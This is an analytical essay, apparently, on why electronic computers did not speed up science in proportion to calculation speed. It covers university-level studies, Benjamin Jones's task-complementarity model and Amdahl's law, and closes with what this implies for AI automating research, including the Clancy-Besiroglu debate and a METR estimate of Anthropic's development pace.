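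The choice of universities makes this more likely. Every university in the sample had a computer by 1969, so 1968 was the last year in which any were without one. Only universities that installed one by 1958 could therefore contribute to the ten-year results. History of Information's *There are Forty Computers on American University Campuses* quotes a 1967 book that put the number on all American campuses in 1957 at 40. If that is roughly right, the ten-year results depend on a few dozen early universities and a shrinking group of late ones. The sample ranges from MIT, one of the first to get a computer, to Temple Junior College. If small colleges were among the last to install one, they were a poor guide to how MIT's physics department would have grown without a computer.

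The results on breadth have another problem. Aldighieri and Malpassi report that papers in the calculation-heavy physical sciences gained 1.8 topics each relative to the others, although a typical paper has only about two. In their subfield estimates, they entered zero topics whenever a university had published nothing in a subfield that year. The average in those estimates is only 0.43 topics, which suggests that around four in five entries were empty. This average would rise whenever a university began to publish in a new subfield, even if no paper became broader. If they entered zeros for citations in the same way, those results would be inflated too.

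### A reversed sign

Even for computer papers, the estimated effect of having a computer depends on the method. An older standard method gives a decrease of about two papers a year, while two newer methods both give an increase of about 5.4.

The older method can mislead because its comparison group also includes universities that already have a computer. Suppose a computer raises a university's annual output by two papers for each year since its installation. University A installed one in 1955 and university B in 1960. Between 1959 and 1962, B goes from zero extra papers a year to four, while A goes from eight to fourteen. Because B gained four and A gained six, the comparison makes B's computer appear to have reduced the university's output by two papers a year.

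The newer method compares B only with universities that still have no computer. Aldighieri and Malpassi were right to use it, since a new computer is unlikely to make people mention computers less. The reversal shows how much their results depend on which universities serve as the comparison, but it is no reason to reject those results.

### Who used the computers

Researchers who used computers went on to publish about four times as many papers over their careers as those who did not, and received 4.3 times as many citations. But they had been more successful before their university had a machine. They had already published about 25 percent more and received about 81 percent more citations. (Aldighieri and Malpassi give 22 and 60 percent, but they seem to have read logarithms directly as percentages here, which they did not do for the career figures.)

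The 20 percent citation advantage of computer papers is less open to this objection, because it comes from comparing computer papers with other papers by the same researcher. However, computer time was scarce, and researchers may have saved it for their most promising projects. When Aldighieri and Malpassi also adjusted for the content of the papers, the overall advantage hardly changed, but the extra chance of reaching the top 1 percent fell by almost half.

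The best test would follow the same people before and after they got access. Aldighieri and Malpassi (2025) tried this in *General Purpose Technologies and the Evolution of Science*, an earlier version of the study, but called their results inconclusive. The database can confuse people with similar names, and only about 10 percent of its papers from 1940–1970 list any author's affiliation.

They suggested studying doctoral students instead, since students rarely change universities. NSF's *The Impact of Early Computing Technology on Doctoral Research* is an approved application for such a study, covering the same twenty years. The study would reduce the problem of established researchers moving to universities with computers, although ambitious students might also have chosen those universities.

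### Citations and the progress of science

More citations do not necessarily mean more discoveries, because a paper that describes a useful program can be cited for years without revealing anything new about nature. Computer papers scored 18 to 32 percent higher than other papers on a standard index of how much a paper combines references from journals rarely cited together. But they scored no higher on a measure of disruption, the extent to which a paper replaces earlier research rather than adding to it, based on whether later papers cite it without also citing the older works it built on.

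Aldighieri and Malpassi also report that patents were no more likely to cite computer papers. The evidence for this is weak because the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a large increase or a moderate decrease.

Even a correct estimate of the effect on universities with computers would not give the effect on science as a whole. If a chemist moved from a university without a computer to one with a computer, the second university would gain papers and the first would lose them, but the total number of chemistry papers might not rise. Only 1 percent of papers can be in the top 1 percent, so a university can increase its share of those papers only if the share of others falls. The comparison could also miss real progress, because a program written at one university might help chemists everywhere without widening the difference between universities with and without computers.

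The study also provides no direct evidence on the effects of replacing people with machines, because it does not count human computers. Some departments may have had many and others none. If one professor stopped paying an assistant to calculate and another attempted a problem for the first time, the data would show only that each had written a computer paper. Papers and citations both rose in calculation-heavy subjects, which favors the view that new problems mattered but cannot show how much of the gain came from them.

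### Later research computing

By the 2000s every research university had computers, so economists had to study smaller differences in access to computing. Boudou and McKeon (2024), in *Innovation Under Resource Constraints*, use XSEDE, an American program that let researchers apply for time on a network of supercomputers. The way XSEDE allocated time lets them separate the effect of more computing from the strengths of the applicants. These researchers already had ordinary computers, whereas the universities of the 1950s were getting their first.

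Researchers at Clemson University compared departments with and without access to one of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. According to HPCwire's *Making the Case for HPC Just Got Easier* (2015), chemistry departments with access were twice as efficient at producing research, and civil engineering departments were 35 percent more efficient. Physics and evolutionary biology gained less, while computer science, economics and English gained nothing. As in the 1950s and 1960s, the benefit varied greatly by subject. But universities that can afford a leading supercomputer probably have other advantages, so the doubling in chemistry is likely an overestimate of the supercomputer's effect.

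Studies of spending have the same weakness. At five American research universities, salaries for staff who supported research computing accounted for 39 percent of the variation in the number of publications, and machine capacity accounted for 15 percent, according to *Quantitative analysis of the value of investment in research facilities* (2025). *Application of the Cyberinfrastructure Production Function Model to R1 Institutions* (2025) reports a similar pattern. This could mean that expert help was scarcer than computing power, but growing universities presumably hired more staff of every kind, including researchers. In the first study, each additional $100,000 in salaries is associated with 135 more papers, or about $740 a paper, which is far too little to be the full cost of producing them.

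Aldighieri and Malpassi cite work by the economists Agrawal and Goldfarb (2008) on early computer networks and collaboration between researchers. A network makes it easier to work with someone at another university, which can help even in a subject that requires no calculation. The subjects that benefit most from networks may therefore not be the same ones that benefited most from the first computers.

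## Why faster calculation did not speed up science in proportion

Calculation became roughly 100,000 times faster between 1945 and 1970. Nobody thinks science as a whole sped up by even a thousandth of that factor, which would have meant doing a century's work every year, and no long-run statistic on papers, research or the economy contains a jump of that size. The usual explanation is that calculation was only one of many things research required, and the others stayed slow. Economists have turned this idea into a model that can be used to estimate how large a gain to expect.

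### Papers, research effort and economic growth

*Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020) combines four databases to estimate how fast the scientific literature has grown since the seventeenth century.

| Period | Growth per year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 |
| 1815–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 |
| Since 1952 | 5.08% | 14.0 |

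Growth did pick up around the time the first universities got computers. At the earlier rate, the literature would become 2.1 times as large in twenty years, compared with 2.7 times at the later rate. But even in 1957, only a few dozen American campuses had a computer. The estimates also use the total number of papers ever published, which responds slowly to a change in annual output, so the acceleration probably began before 1952. Recovery from the war is a more likely cause than computers. The literature grew even faster between 1815 and 1881, long before electronic computers.

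Since the war, the physical and technical sciences have grown by 5.51 percent a year and the life sciences by 4.79 percent. This difference would fit with computers helping the subjects that calculated most, but it is small, and differences in funding could explain it just as well. Bornmann and colleagues did not test any causes, but they think the growth came from more researchers. They cite Fanelli and Larivière (2016), who studied more than 40,000 scientists who began publishing between 1900 and 1998. After adjusting for coauthors, Fanelli and Larivière found that the number of papers per scientist had not risen overall, and in most cases had fallen. So computers do not seem to have made the average scientist write more papers, though they may have made the papers better.

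The number of papers published is a poor measure of what research achieved. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2017) measured research productivity by dividing economic growth by research effort. They estimated effort as the number of researchers that US spending on research and other intellectual products, such as software and films, could have hired at the average earnings of male college graduates. A computer therefore counts as the number of people its price could have hired, so replacing human computers with something cheaper should raise measured research productivity.

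Research productivity fell by a factor of 41 between the 1930s and the 2000s, while research effort rose by a factor of 23. Most of the fall comes from the rise in effort, since economic productivity kept growing at somewhat more than half its earlier rate. The computer chip industry saw a similar decline. Chip makers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years for decades, but by 2014 this took 18 times as many researchers as in 1971, even though they could use the faster computers their industry had made possible.

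Productivity in the whole economy did not rise in step with the spread of computers either. Total factor productivity is the output businesses get from a given combination of labor and capital. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *MFP, output, and combined inputs* and *Contributions to labor productivity growth* give the following averages for American businesses outside farming.

| Period | Growth in total factor productivity per year | Growth in output per hour per year |
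|---|---|---|
| 1948–1960 | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| 1960–1973 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 1973–1981 | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| 1981–1997 | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| 1997–2005 | 1.7% | 3.3% |
| 2005–2018 | 0.4% | 1.4% |

Productivity grew fastest between 1960 and 1973. Growth then slowed sharply, although computers kept getting faster and more common, and picked up for a few years around 2000. In 2025 productivity grew by 0.8 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). Discoveries take years to reach factories and offices, so research done on computers probably contributed very little to productivity growth in the 1950s.

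None of these figures isolates the effect of computers, because research staff, funding and other influences on science changed over the same decades. Economists could compare universities with and without computers, but they cannot observe how the whole United States would have done without them. If computers had made research a quarter more productive and something else had cancelled that gain, the national figures would look the same as if neither had happened.

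### Research as a set of tasks

A model can help where the statistics cannot. Benjamin Jones treats research as a set of tasks that all have to be done, such as choosing a question, building equipment, running experiments, calculating and writing up. In his 2025 paper, the rate of progress is

Ż = ζZ^φ × [average of r^θ over all tasks]^(1/θ)

Z is whatever the research is meant to improve, such as life expectancy, and Ż is how fast it improves. Each task's r is how much of that task the researchers get done. The constant ζ only sets the scale, and φ describes whether past progress makes further progress easier or harder. The complementarity parameter, θ, determines how strongly the slow tasks hold back the rest.

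Suppose research has two equally important tasks, both starting at 1, and researchers become 100 times as productive at one of them. If θ is 1, the formula is an ordinary average, and progress rises to 50.5. As θ approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, which gives 10. At θ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which gives 1.98 and would reach only 2 even if researchers became infinitely productive at the improved task. As θ falls further, the result approaches 1 because progress depends more and more on the slower task.

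### If calculation cost nothing

At θ = −1, the formula works like the total time for a project whose steps are done one after another. Suppose a 100-day project spends 10 percent of its time and budget on calculation. If calculation becomes instant and free, the project takes 90 days, and research goes 100/90 = 1.11 times as fast. The group can also spend its human computers' wages on the other tasks, which raises the budget for those tasks from 90 to 100 percent of the total. If those tasks speed up in proportion, they take 81 days instead of 90, and research goes 100/81 = 1.23 times as fast.

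For any share s of the budget, progress rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s) if the group does not reuse the savings, and by a factor of 1/(1 − s)² if it does.

| Share of budget spent on calculation | Savings not reused | Savings spent on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| One third | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |

The last row might describe an office that did little except make tables, but hardly any research laboratory spent its money that way. Langley's 75 human computers made up between 2 and 8 percent of its staff in 1942, and a smaller share of its wage bill. If calculation's share of spending had matched that share of staff, free calculation would have raised the pace of Langley's research by 5 to 18 percent, even if the laboratory had reused the savings. If all 400 or so women the department had trained by 1946 had worked there at once, the gain would have been only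 about 30 percent. These figures leave out calculation that engineers did themselves, but they indicate the rough size of the gain at a laboratory famous for its human computers.

Benjamin Jones uses a share of one third because about that much of American research spending goes on things other than staff, including buildings, materials and laboratory instruments as well as computers. He shows that if only half of that share became infinitely productive, progress would rise by a factor of 1.44 instead of 2.25.

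Most of these gains come from the first increases in speed. In the 100-day project, making calculation ten times as fast reduces the total to 91 days. Making it 1,000 times as fast reduces the total to 90.01 days, which saves less than one more day. Someone who already had a good desk calculator or punched-card machine might therefore have gained little from using a computer on the same problem.

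Computer designers know the 1/(1 − s) rule as the limiting case of Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. If a fraction p of a program's running time goes into a part that becomes k times as fast, the whole program becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/k) times as fast. Benjamin Jones points out that this is a weighted harmonic mean of the speeds of the parts, so Amdahl's law is the case θ = −1. With a day of set-up, ENIAC needed 49 hours to produce a firing table of 3,000 trajectories. Infinitely fast calculation would have reduced that only to the 24 hours of set-up, about half the total.

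Amdahl's law leaves out any gain from spending the money saved on calculation on other tasks, and in research that gain is uncertain. Martin Schwarzschild estimated that once he and Richard Härm had fast computers, they were stuck 90 percent of the time. A human computer's wages could not have bought more of Schwarzschild's thinking. When the remaining tasks depend on a few people or on rare equipment, the gain is probably closer to Amdahl's limit of 1/(1 − s).

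### Can the history of arithmetic reveal θ?

These results depend on θ being about −1. Benjamin Jones takes this value from his work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technical fields, and found that θ was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median one. However, they studied how the abilities of different team members combine, not how people combine with machines. A weak coauthor may hold back a paper differently from the way a slow calculation does.

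He therefore adds an argument from history. If an important research task improves enormously and progress does not take off, θ must be low. He would need a lifetime by hand to invert the matrix for one large regression, the standard method for measuring how one quantity varies with others. His computer does it in a minute, yet economists' understanding of the economy has not improved nearly as much. He makes the same argument about telescopes and microscopes, and in her comment on his paper, the economist Bronwyn Hall makes it about computing in particle physics.

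Stanford economist Charles Jones makes a similar argument about the economy as a whole in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He observes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive. Computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test, tasks that Jones calls weak links.

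The same reasoning applies to software, which makes up about 2 percent of the US economy according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post about his paper. By the 1/(1 − s) rule, an unlimited supply of the software people already use would make the country about 2 percent richer.

In his talk *AI in Research & Development*, Benjamin Jones (2026) gives a much larger figure, saying that calculations per dollar have risen by a factor of about 10¹⁷ over five decades while total factor productivity has about tripled. The 10¹⁷ figure seems too high, because computing per dollar would have had to double about every eleven months for fifty years. Doubling every two years gives a factor of about 34 million, which is much closer to Charles Jones's figure. But the argument hardly depends on which number is right, since both are enormous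 compared with a tripling.

A better test is to calculate how much faster research should have become for different values of θ. The next table shows the results from the general version of Benjamin Jones's formula, assuming that calculation became 100,000 times as productive and that researchers could move their money to wherever it helped most.

| θ | Calculation was 10% of spending | Calculation was one third of spending |
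|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10,000 times as fast | 33,000 times as fast |
| 0 | 3.2 | 46 |
| −0.5 | 1.36 | 3.3 |
| −1 | 1.23 | 2.2 |
| Only the slowest task counts | 1.11 | 1.5 |

Values of θ well above zero are clearly wrong, because they imply that science became thousands of times faster, and it did not, even allowing for bad statistics. At θ = 0, the predicted speedup depends heavily on the share of spending that went to calculation. A 46-fold speedup would have been obvious, but a threefold one between 1945 and 1970 is less than 5 percent a year, which other changes could have hidden. Below zero, the predictions differ too little for national statistics to distinguish them. The history of arithmetic therefore supports the claim that slow tasks limit research, but it does not show that θ is −1 rather than −0.5 or −3. The figure of −1 depends on the study of teams.

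### Progress may have become harder

Research problems may also have become harder as computers improved, which would hide some of the computers' benefit. Benjamin Jones allows for this with φ. If φ is 0, for example, doubling Z halves the percentage growth that the same effort produces. He cites evidence that φ is below 1 for both the economy and computer chips, so steady percentage growth requires more and more research.

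Bloom and colleagues estimate that American research productivity fell by about 5.1 percent a year from the 1930s to the 2000s. A decline at that rate would cancel a one-time gain of 23 percent in about four years, and a gain of 125 percent in about sixteen. So even if computers helped research as much as the model predicts at θ = −1, research productivity would still have fallen over the period as a whole.

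The decline may be partly because researchers have more to learn before they can contribute, and faster arithmetic does not help them learn it. Bloom and colleagues cite Benjamin Jones's finding that inventors now file their first patents at a later age and work in larger teams.

But whether ideas have become harder to find depends on what counts as an equal amount of progress. Bloom and colleagues treat equal percentage improvements as equal progress, so going from 1,000 transistors to 2,000 counts as much as going from a billion to two billion. If they counted each added transistor equally, they would find that chip research had become vastly more productive. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the paper, asks why constant percentage growth should be the standard. Percentage growth is a reasonable measure for living standards, which economists usually compare in percentages,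 but knowledge about stars or proteins has no obvious percentage scale.

Charles Jones recognizes a similar problem in his own argument. Average income in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. In the published version of his essay, which Conversable Economist quotes, he notes that many of these inventions also automated parts of research, yet apparently none of them changed the long-run growth rate. In slides for a talk on the same essay, he suggests they may have kept growth from slowing. If so, steady growth does not show that computers contributed little.

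Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no more tasks from people, US businesses would have lost 87 percent of their growth in total factor productivity up to 2023. This figure covers every kind of automation, from tractors to software, not just computers. It is also very uncertain. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic". But the estimate illustrates how automation can provide most of a country's growth without making that growth accelerate.

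### Faster calculation does not mean better answers

Research could also have failed to speed up because a large increase in calculation often improves an answer by a much smaller factor, even when no other task is holding the research back. A computer 100,000 times as fast can run a weather model in the same time on a grid only about 46 times as fine. It can handle a molecule only about five times as large with one of the most accurate standard methods in chemistry, and it can reduce the error in a Monte Carlo calculation about 300-fold.

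Benjamin Jones's regression example may be an even more extreme case. Running the same regression a million times as fast gives the same answer. An economist can use the extra speed to try other models or larger data sets, but each addition may help less than the last. The history of economics could then look the way it does even if θ were higher than Jones thinks, because the calculation task improved much less than the speed of the machine.

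Poor measurement makes this hard to settle. In his talk, Benjamin Jones says it is hard to know how to measure progress in economics, and says only that it does not seem to have accelerated radically. Total factor productivity mostly reflects what businesses produce and sell. A better theory of stars does not affect it, and a more accurate public weather forecast does so only if it helps a business produce more. Bornmann and colleagues warn that paper counts depend on how finely researchers divide their results, and that more papers do not necessarily mean more useful knowledge.

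Weather forecasting is one of the few fields with a good direct measure of progress. The skill of 36-hour wind forecasts only doubled while the computers became more than 500 times faster, so progress lagged behind calculation speed in at least this field. In other fields, poor measurement could easily hide a gain of 20 percent, but it is much less likely to hide a gain of several thousandfold.

### Problems that no one had paid for

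The most serious weakness of the free-calculation formula is that it relies on past spending, which leaves out latent demand. Calculated weather forecasts, for example, had a budget share of zero before 1950, so the formula gives 1/(1 − 0) = 1, meaning no gain from free calculation. Yet these forecasts were among the most important things electronic computers made possible.

For a problem too large to solve by hand, the relevant share is the fraction of the total work that hand calculation would have taken. Suppose a project needs 100 days of other work and 9,900 days of calculation. Calculation makes up 99 percent of the total, and eliminating it would cut the project from 10,000 days to 100. But nobody starts such a project by hand, so the 99 percent never appears in any budget. Past budgets cover only the problems that were small enough to attempt, and computers made the least difference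 to those.

Science did not necessarily gain a hundredfold from every such project. If solving a problem had been worth 9,900 days of wages, someone might have paid people to do it by hand. Many of the new calculations were probably worth much less than they would have cost by hand. There are important exceptions, because researchers often can't raise money for valuable work and hiring more people does little to speed up some calculations.

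Spending on computers is evidence that these new uses mattered. If researchers had only kept solving the same problems, with θ at −1, the optimal share of the budget for calculation would have fallen from 10 percent to about 0.04 percent as calculation became 100,000 times as productive. But universities kept buying computers, and by 1971 the median university in Aldighieri and Malpassi's sample had installed eight.

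The wider economy followed a similar pattern. In Charles Jones's slides, information technology accounts for between 3 and 4.5 percent of US value added from 1985 to 2025. He presents this small share as a sign of weak links, since computers are everywhere but their falling prices keep their share of income low. But if computing power per dollar doubled every two years, it rose about a millionfold over those 40 years. With a fixed set of uses and θ at −1, the share should have fallen to roughly a thousandth of its starting level. It stayed at a few percent because people kept finding new uses for computers.

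## What the precedent implies for AI that replaces researchers

AI systems now do part of the research at the companies that build them, and experts disagree about where this will lead. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, describes two views. Some observers expect AI research to become fully automated and AI to improve much faster as a result. Others regard the use of AI in research as a mundane extension of the software researchers already had. The replacement of human computers supports the second view only if arithmetic was representative of researchers' work.

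### Clancy's argument from history

In *The Great Inflection?* (2023), the economist Matt Clancy and the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu debated whether advanced AI would cause explosive economic growth, which they defined as at least ten times the average rate of the past century for at least ten years. In the United States that would be about 20 percent a year instead of 2, or roughly ninety years of ordinary progress in a decade. Besiroglu put the chance at 65 percent if AI automates the vast majority of human tasks, and Clancy put it at 10 to 20 percent.

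Clancy pointed out that machines had already replaced dockworkers, assembly-line workers and human computers. Companies could build as many machines as they wanted, and the displaced workers could do other work, yet American economic growth stayed at about 2 percent a year. Human computers are his most useful example because their work was mental and often part of research, so he could ask why handing more mental work to machines should turn out differently.

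He explained the steady growth with a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. Suppose an invention requires 100 tasks, and 100 people work on them at the same time, one per task. Machines then take over 50 tasks and finish them instantly. The other 50 still take as long as before, so if the 50 displaced workers go home, the invention arrives no sooner. If they retrain and join the others, each remaining task has two people and takes half the time. Automating half of the tasks can therefore at most double the pace.

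Clancy also assumed that inventions get harder, so that each task takes 1 percent more work every year. If machines take over 1 percent of the tasks each year, they free just enough people to do the extra work, and growth stays constant. This result roughly matches the twentieth century, although Clancy picked the two rates to balance and did not measure either. Growth could still explode in his model if automation became much faster or if machines took over every task.

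### Besiroglu's replies

Besiroglu agreed that explosive growth probably requires accelerating or complete automation, and gave reasons to expect such automation. Past machines each automated a small part of production, and companies had to make many expensive changes at once to use them. An AI system that can do whatever a person can could take over many tasks together, with fewer changes to the work around it.

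The early computers fit his description of past automation well. ENIAC calculated trajectories, but scientists couldn't change problems quickly until the Army rewired it. Alvarez's group at Berkeley spent two years writing programs before computers could analyze its film. But adjustment was not always slow, since the effects of computers appeared at American universities within years.

His second reason was that money can buy computing power. Engineers used to design each new machine for its task, whereas AI developers can often get a model to do more tasks by training it with more computation. Besiroglu said that the computation used to train AI systems had doubled every six months for a decade and had grown about 100-million-fold. These figures don't agree, since doubling every six months for ten years is about a million-fold increase, but no workforce could grow by even that much. Clancy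 replied that economic growth had not accelerated during that decade.

Besiroglu also expected automation to raise output by a factor of ten to a hundred even if AI could not do 25 percent of tasks. The lower end of this range is plausible. With the complementarity parameter θ at −1, output would rise 16-fold if AI could do 75 percent of the work without limit and everyone moved to the other 25 percent. A hundredfold increase would require weaker bottlenecks, with θ at about −0.4.

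Clancy answered that "a billion little bottlenecks" would slow the spread of AI from one task to the next. Robots might not be good enough, and some materials are scarce. Regulators require clinical trials, and researchers have to wait for diseases to progress and rockets to fly. Besiroglu thought researchers could shorten much of the waiting by running many experiments at once, designing them better, and simulating some of them.

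The history of computing partly supports both views. Los Alamos simulated fusion because it had no controlled fusion reaction to experiment on. But researchers still had to grow protein crystals, and adding staff did little to speed up the calculation of an orbit. Parallel experiments will help most where researchers can list in advance what they want to try, as the Army could with its firing tables.

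*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of arguments on both sides, criticizes people who expect bottlenecks to stop explosive growth for rarely calculating how much growth the bottlenecks would allow. That was a fair criticism of Clancy's list, but economists have since published such estimates.

### Why steady growth can hide a large contribution

Jones and Tonetti estimate that US business productivity would have grown 87 percent less since 1950 if machines had taken over no further tasks. The steady growth that Clancy describes is consistent with that estimate.

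The reasoning depends on how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs, and on how much the machines' tasks matter to the economy. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti put the difference in the rate of improvement at 3.6 percentage points a year. The share of income that goes to machines and other capital measures how much the machines' tasks matter. In 1950 this share was 35 percent, so the machines' faster improvement added 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.3 points, to annual productivity growth.

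If machines stay confined to the same tasks, those tasks get cheaper and make up a shrinking share of total costs. At a share of 5 percent, the same improvement in machines adds less than 0.2 points. Charles Jones and Tonetti calculate that the share would have fallen almost to zero by 2023 if machines had stayed confined to the same tasks. It rose to 42 percent instead, because machines kept taking over new ones.

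In Clancy's examples, growth did not accelerate when machines replaced human computers and dockworkers, but by this argument it might have nearly stopped if machines had not kept taking over work. The same argument suggests that a computer used only for the sums people did in 1945 would soon have had little left to contribute. Computers instead went on to measure film, plot graphs and set type.

However, the 87 percent figure depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimate of how quickly machines took over tasks. When Charles Jones and Tonetti halve that rate, the machines' lead over people falls from at least 3.6 points a year to at least 0.1, and they give no figure for the lost growth in that case. The figure also depends on the strength of the bottlenecks, for which they use a value equivalent to a θ of about −2.3. With much stronger bottlenecks, the lost growth is 57 percent.

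At θ = −1, the value Benjamin Jones prefers, the loss is 134 percent, so productivity would have fallen. For that to happen, everything apart from the machines' lead would have had to get worse by at least 0.9 percent a year, which is hard to believe. Either the bottlenecks in the whole economy are stronger than θ = −1 implies, or ChatGPT overestimated how fast automation spread. In February 2026, the two economists attributed "around half" of past growth to automation, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026).

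### Two simulated futures

Charles Jones and Tonetti then used their model to run two simulations of the next few decades. In both, growth funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, which raises growth again. The simulations differ in how fast machines improve.

If machines throughout the economy keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have historically, growth rises from 2 percent a year now to only 2.5 percent in 2075. Average income in 2060 is then only 13 percent higher than if growth had never changed. If machines everywhere instead improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where their lead was 9.5 points, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income in the model then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. This impossible result arises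 because the model puts no limit on growth once machines do everything.

They ran each simulation with three assumptions about the distant future: that 3 percent of tasks are never automated, that the share left to people shrinks toward zero without reaching it, or that machines eventually do everything. In the slower simulation, this choice makes no visible difference for 75 years, so the economy can look ordinary for a long time even if machines will one day do all the work.

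Other assumptions matter more. Charles Jones and Tonetti used introspection to choose the rate at which people improve at their tasks, 0.5 percent a year. They also assume that research uses the same mix of people and machines as the rest of the economy, so neither simulation covers the case AI companies are aiming for, in which AI automates research long before it automates plumbing or nursing.

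The results are also still changing. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) discusses a version in which the faster simulation reaches 13 percent growth by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30 percent by then, mainly because the blogger thinks automation will come earlier than Charles Jones allows for. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI developers to bottlenecks, which economists consider a serious constraint on growth.

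One of their simpler examples shows how much depends on what displaced workers do. In it, AI becomes infinitely good at all the mental work that could be done on a computer, which accounts for a third of the economy. They calculate that output would rise by only 18 percent if the amount of work on every other task stayed the same. If the displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks and were as good at them as the people already there, the resources for those tasks would rise by half, and output would rise by nearly 80 percent. Clancy makes the same point about retraining, on a smaller scale. Some of Langley's human computers did retrain as programmers and engineers, but an accountant may find it harder to become an electrician.

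### When machines take over more of the research

Benjamin Jones asks how much faster a laboratory with a fixed budget could work if machines took over some of its researchers' tasks. In his main example, θ is −1, the laboratory spends two thirds of its budget on people, and wages and equipment prices stay the same. The laboratory moves its money to where it helps most.

He then finds the upper limit by supposing that machines become infinitely good at every task they perform, so that only the tasks left to people cost anything. If machines take over 25 percent of the researchers' tasks, people keep tasks that used to take up half the budget (75 percent of two thirds). At θ = −1, halving the necessary spending makes progress 4 times as fast. If machines take over 90 percent, the remaining tasks used to take up one fifteenth of the budget, and progress is 225 (15²) times as fast.

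These limits include more than the effect of replacing researchers, because Benjamin Jones's calculation also makes "everything else", which covers buildings, materials and telescopes, infinitely productive. That change would speed up progress 2.25-fold even if researchers kept all their tasks. The right-hand column of the next table uses the same formula but keeps everything except the researchers' tasks as it is today.

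| Share of researchers' tasks that machines take over | Everything else also becomes infinitely productive | Everything else stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.25 times as fast | 1 |
| 25% | 4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 9 | 2.25 |
| 90% | 225 | 6.25 |
| 100% | No limit | 9 |

A laboratory that spends a third of its money on equipment, materials and buildings could therefore work at most nine times as fast with free and perfect researchers, unless those researchers also found ways to need less equipment. In a field where such costs are 5 percent of spending, the limit would be 400 times as fast. Benjamin Jones similarly thinks a superintelligent AI could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, but perhaps only modestly in drug development or particle physics.

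He also calculates what it would take to make progress ten times as fast. If people keep more than about half of their present tasks, no increase in the machines' productivity is enough. If machines take over 60 percent of the tasks, they have to become about 100 times as productive as today's research machines, and at 80 percent, about 10 times. So once machines do more than half the tasks, automating more of them is a good substitute for making the machines much more productive at a few.

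Like the estimates for free calculation, these figures don't account for the possibility that research gets harder later. They also leave out latent demand. Cheap AI researchers might be most useful on problems that nobody can afford to work on today. A mathematician can't pay a hundred colleagues to spend a year on a hundred unlikely approaches to a problem, but could have AI systems try them all.

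### What one narrow replacement can tell us

Human computers made up 2 to 8 percent of Langley's staff in 1942. The next table shows how much faster research becomes when a given share of its total costs disappears and the money goes to the remaining tasks. The second column follows Clancy's model, in which the slowest task alone determines the speed of research.

| Share of research that becomes free | Only the slowest task counts | θ = −1 | θ = −0.5 |
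|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 times as fast | 1.11 | 1.17 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

When machines take over 5 percent of research, the predicted speedups range from 1.05 to 1.17 times, and no statistics on mid-century science are good enough to tell these apart. So we would not know which column to use for AI even if we knew everything about how human computers were replaced. The choice matters much more when machines take over 90 percent of research, because the predictions then range from 10 to 1,000 times.

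Faster calculation did not make research thousands of times faster, and neither will an AI system that performs a single research task thousands of times faster than people. The precedent applies to a system that only reads papers or only predicts protein shapes, but much less to one that also chooses the question, plans the experiment and interprets the result.

Electronic computers also left the slow tasks to the people who already did them. When Schwarzschild's models of stars began to run quickly, he had to decide more often what to try next, and no machine could help him. If an AI system could have made that decision, the next calculation could have started immediately. The shift from human to electronic computers includes no example of this, so it cannot show how fast research goes when both the calculation and the decision are automated.

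Clancy is right that more tasks may turn out to need people than AI developers expect. But that depends on what AI will be able to do, and we can learn little about that from a machine that only did arithmetic, so better evidence has to come from AI itself.

### Research at the AI companies

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. From August to October 2026, it examined internal data at the AI company Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen of its employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the results. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80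 percent of the current acceleration.

The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Since October 2025 the number had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the result fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to the tests than other companies' are.

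AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's finding is narrower, because much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how well this carries over to more complex work. An index of test scores also has no natural unit, so "twice as fast" means twice as many points a year, not necessarily twice as many discoveries.

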